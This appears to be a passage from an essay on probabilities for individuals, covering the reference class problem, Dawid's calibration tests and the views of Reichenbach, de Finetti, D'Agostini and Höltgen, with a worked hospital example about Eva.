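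Dawid shows that we still have to choose a reference class even under exchangeability. Suppose many students sit many exams, and we want the risk that Karl will fail Statistics. He fails 10 percent of his other exams, while 50 percent of the other students fail Statistics. We can use Karl's own record and say 10 percent if we have no reason to single out any exam, or use the Statistics results and say 50 percent if we have no reason to single out any student. Either answer is reasonable for someone who has only that one set of results. Someone who has both should combine them with everyone else's results in all the exams. This can be done in principle, but Dawid says it requires advanced mathematics and is far from easy.

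Another suggestion is to keep adding details about Eva until the frequency stops changing. Dawid sees no good reason to expect it to settle. As we add details, fewer patients match her, until the class contains only Eva. Its frequency of illness is then 0 or 100 percent, and nobody can find out which in time to use it.

S. D. Hart, Michie and Cooke, writing in 2007 about predictions of violence, tried to express the difficulty as a margin of error. For a card game that a player wins 75 percent of the time, they gave a range of 74 to 76 percent for 10,000 deals and 12 to 99 percent for a single deal. Dawid objects that the share of wins in a single deal can only be 0 or 100 percent, so the second range describes nothing. The 75 percent already expresses the uncertainty about one deal.

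### From the patient back to the group

Since no route from group to individual is entirely satisfactory, *On Individual Risk* also tries the reverse. It starts with a forecast for each individual, however the forecaster arrived at it, and asks which frequencies the forecasts have to match. The individuals need not be alike. The checker begins with a weak test of calibration and makes it stricter by checking more and more groups. For the hospital, it might go like this:

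| Forecasts for the 1,000 patients | Average over all patients | Each stated value separately | Carriers and non-carriers separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent for 130 non-carriers who stay healthy, 0 for everyone else | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 13 percent for everyone | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 40 percent for carriers, 10 percent for the others | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If forecasters know only whether each patient has the gene, they have to give one number to all carriers and one to all non-carriers. Only the forecasts 40 and 10 then pass every test. Dawid gives a similar example with a score that sorts people into nine categories by their risk of violence. The only forecasts that pass are the actual reoffending rates in each category.

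With more detailed information, every patient may get a different forecast, and the forecasts can't be read from a simple table of frequencies. The tests still narrow the choice because, as with the weather, any two sets of forecasts that use the same information and pass every test in an endless series must come to agree.

These judgments depend on the information available. If nobody has tested for the gene, the checker can't fairly look at carriers separately, and 13 percent for everyone is as good as any forecast can be. The second doctor gives 40 percent to the tenth of patients who carry the gene and 10 percent to the rest, which averages to the first doctor's 13 percent. Among the carriers, the third doctor's forecasts of 50 and 30 percent average to the second doctor's 40. Dawid thinks that people should use the more detailed information when they have it, but that they gain nothing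 by speculating about the risks they would have found if they had known more.

The main weakness of this approach is that it doesn't determine the probability for any one person. Suppose the second doctor tells Eva 90 percent instead of 40 and changes no other forecast. The average forecast for the carriers rises from 40 to 40.5 percent, but luck alone typically moves the frequency among 100 carriers by about 5 points, so a checker wouldn't notice the change. Even in an endless series, a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass.

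Dawid considers a prisoner up for parole, whom he calls Cain. He says there is no such thing as Cain's true risk of violence. Instead, he would ask himself at what odds he would bet on Cain committing a violent act, given everything he knew about Cain and other prisoners. Other people could then check Dawid's whole record of forecasts, and if it was good, they could have "some limited confidence" in this one.

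Dawid also sees a case for ignoring some of the information. In the hospital, the 13 percent comes from 1,000 patients and has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. The 30 percent for carriers with healthy mothers comes from 50 patients and has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The more detailed number is more informative for Eva if it is right, but it is harder to get right and to check. For decisions such as parole, Dawid suggests that a law could list the characteristics that count.

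### Does the patient have a probability of her own?

Von Mises would have accepted 13, 40 and 30 percent as probabilities in three different groups and rejected all of them as statements about Eva. He held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person, even if we know that person's health in detail. On this view, the doctors don't disagree, because they are describing different groups. But Eva still has to decide whether to have treatment, and the view gives her no reason to rely on one group's figure rather than another's.

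Reichenbach agreed that a probability belongs to a class, but he wanted to explain how people can use it for a single case. In *Probability and Induction*, he imagines a doctor who predicts from statistics that a friend of ours will die of tuberculosis. We want to know about our friend, not about other patients. Reichenbach calls the prediction a "posit", a statement we treat as true in order to act, as a gambler does when betting on a number. Its "weight" is the frequency in the class. He argued that we are justified in relying on the posit because regularly acting on the posits with the greatest weight brings the most success in the long run.

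Reichenbach's rule for choosing the reference class is to take the narrowest one with reliable statistics. A careful doctor, for example, will order an X-ray and use the death rate among patients with similar X-rays. Reichenbach supported the rule with the example of a class in which half the cases have some property. If we can split the class into two equal parts where the frequencies are 1/4 and 3/4, we can guess right 75 percent of the time instead of 50.

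This argument needs a small change for Eva's hospital. Both doctors' forecasts are below one half for carriers and non-carriers alike, so the best guess is always that the patient will stay healthy, and it is right 870 times in 1,000 with or without the gene test. The narrower class helps only when we consider what is at stake, as Reichenbach allowed. Suppose a treatment costs 1 and always prevents the illness, which costs 5. The treatment is worth having if the risk is above 20 percent. If patients believe the first doctor, they all refuse it, and the total cost is 650. If they believe the second doctor, the carriers accept it, and the total is 550, made up of 100 for treating carriers and 450 for illness among non-carriers.

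The rule doesn't work for Alfred, because the narrowest class that contains him has no other members. Reichenbach thought that we can then only look for more data on the overlap. To explain why the long run should matter to someone who makes a decision once, he argued that each of us acts on probabilities all the time, as when we post a letter or go to catch a tram, and that all these actions form one long series. This seems weak for grave decisions, because if Eva refuses treatment and dies, her success in everyday decisions does little to make up for it.

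For de Finetti, the 40 percent is the doctor's degree of belief, not a property of Eva. We can verify whether she falls ill, but not the probability. On this view, a forecast for one person is meaningful without a long run of similar cases, and doctors with different information can disagree. But if another coherent doctor looks at the same records and tells Eva 90 percent, no outcome would prove that doctor wrong, and de Finetti can only ask how carefully the doctor reasoned.

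It also doesn't help Eva choose between the doctors. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller recommends that doctors interpret probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients, because this avoids some of the problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the real problem is deciding which objective considerations to use, and that Fuller's proposal doesn't solve it. A doctor who calls the 40 percent a belief still has to decide whether to base it on all carriers or only on those with healthy mothers.

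D'Agostini also treats probability as degree of belief, but he rejects the requirement that the event be verifiable. In a demonstration with his six boxes, which hold from zero to five white balls, he draws six times from a random box, replacing the ball each time. If two of the draws are white, the probability that the box holds exactly two white balls is 44 percent. He then shuffles the box back among the others without opening it. The audience is disappointed, but D'Agostini argues that nobody has any reason to give up the 44 percent. He compares this to a phone that shows a circle on a map with a 68 percent probability that its owner is inside. Hardly anyone objects that they will never learn their exact location.

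Jolie's case supports D'Agostini. After her operation, nobody can learn whether she would have developed breast cancer without it. A follower of de Finetti could treat the 87 percent as the price of a bet that is called off if she has surgery, but she had the surgery, so the bet will never be settled. If a probability had to concern an event that someone will eventually verify, the 87 percent would have stopped being a probability as soon as she acted on it. But D'Agostini's argument shows only that such a number can make sense, and doesn't help us find out whether 87 percent was a good forecast.

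Höltgen thinks Jolie and her doctors were right to call the 87 percent her risk, provided they understood that it depended on a method. He defines a method as a way of describing a person, for example as a woman with a certain mutation, and turning that description into a number. The same description can lead to different numbers if doctors use different tables. He therefore thinks people should choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the cases they care about, rather than look for the one right reference class. A hospital can use either doctor's forecasts to plan how many beds it will need, since both predict 130 patients, but it should use the second doctor's to decide whom to treat.

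On this view, Eva should judge the 40 percent by how well the method has worked, not by whether she falls ill. She should also ask whether acting on such forecasts is a good policy, rather than judging her decision only by how it turns out. But the argument for following a policy relies on calibration over many decisions with similar stakes, and Höltgen admits that this is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few grave choices, such as how to treat breast cancer. He thinks a method's good record still gives some reason to expect the event, and more reason the higher the forecast. He suggests it may be sensible to be more averse to risk in these choices than when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because errors have so few chances to average out.
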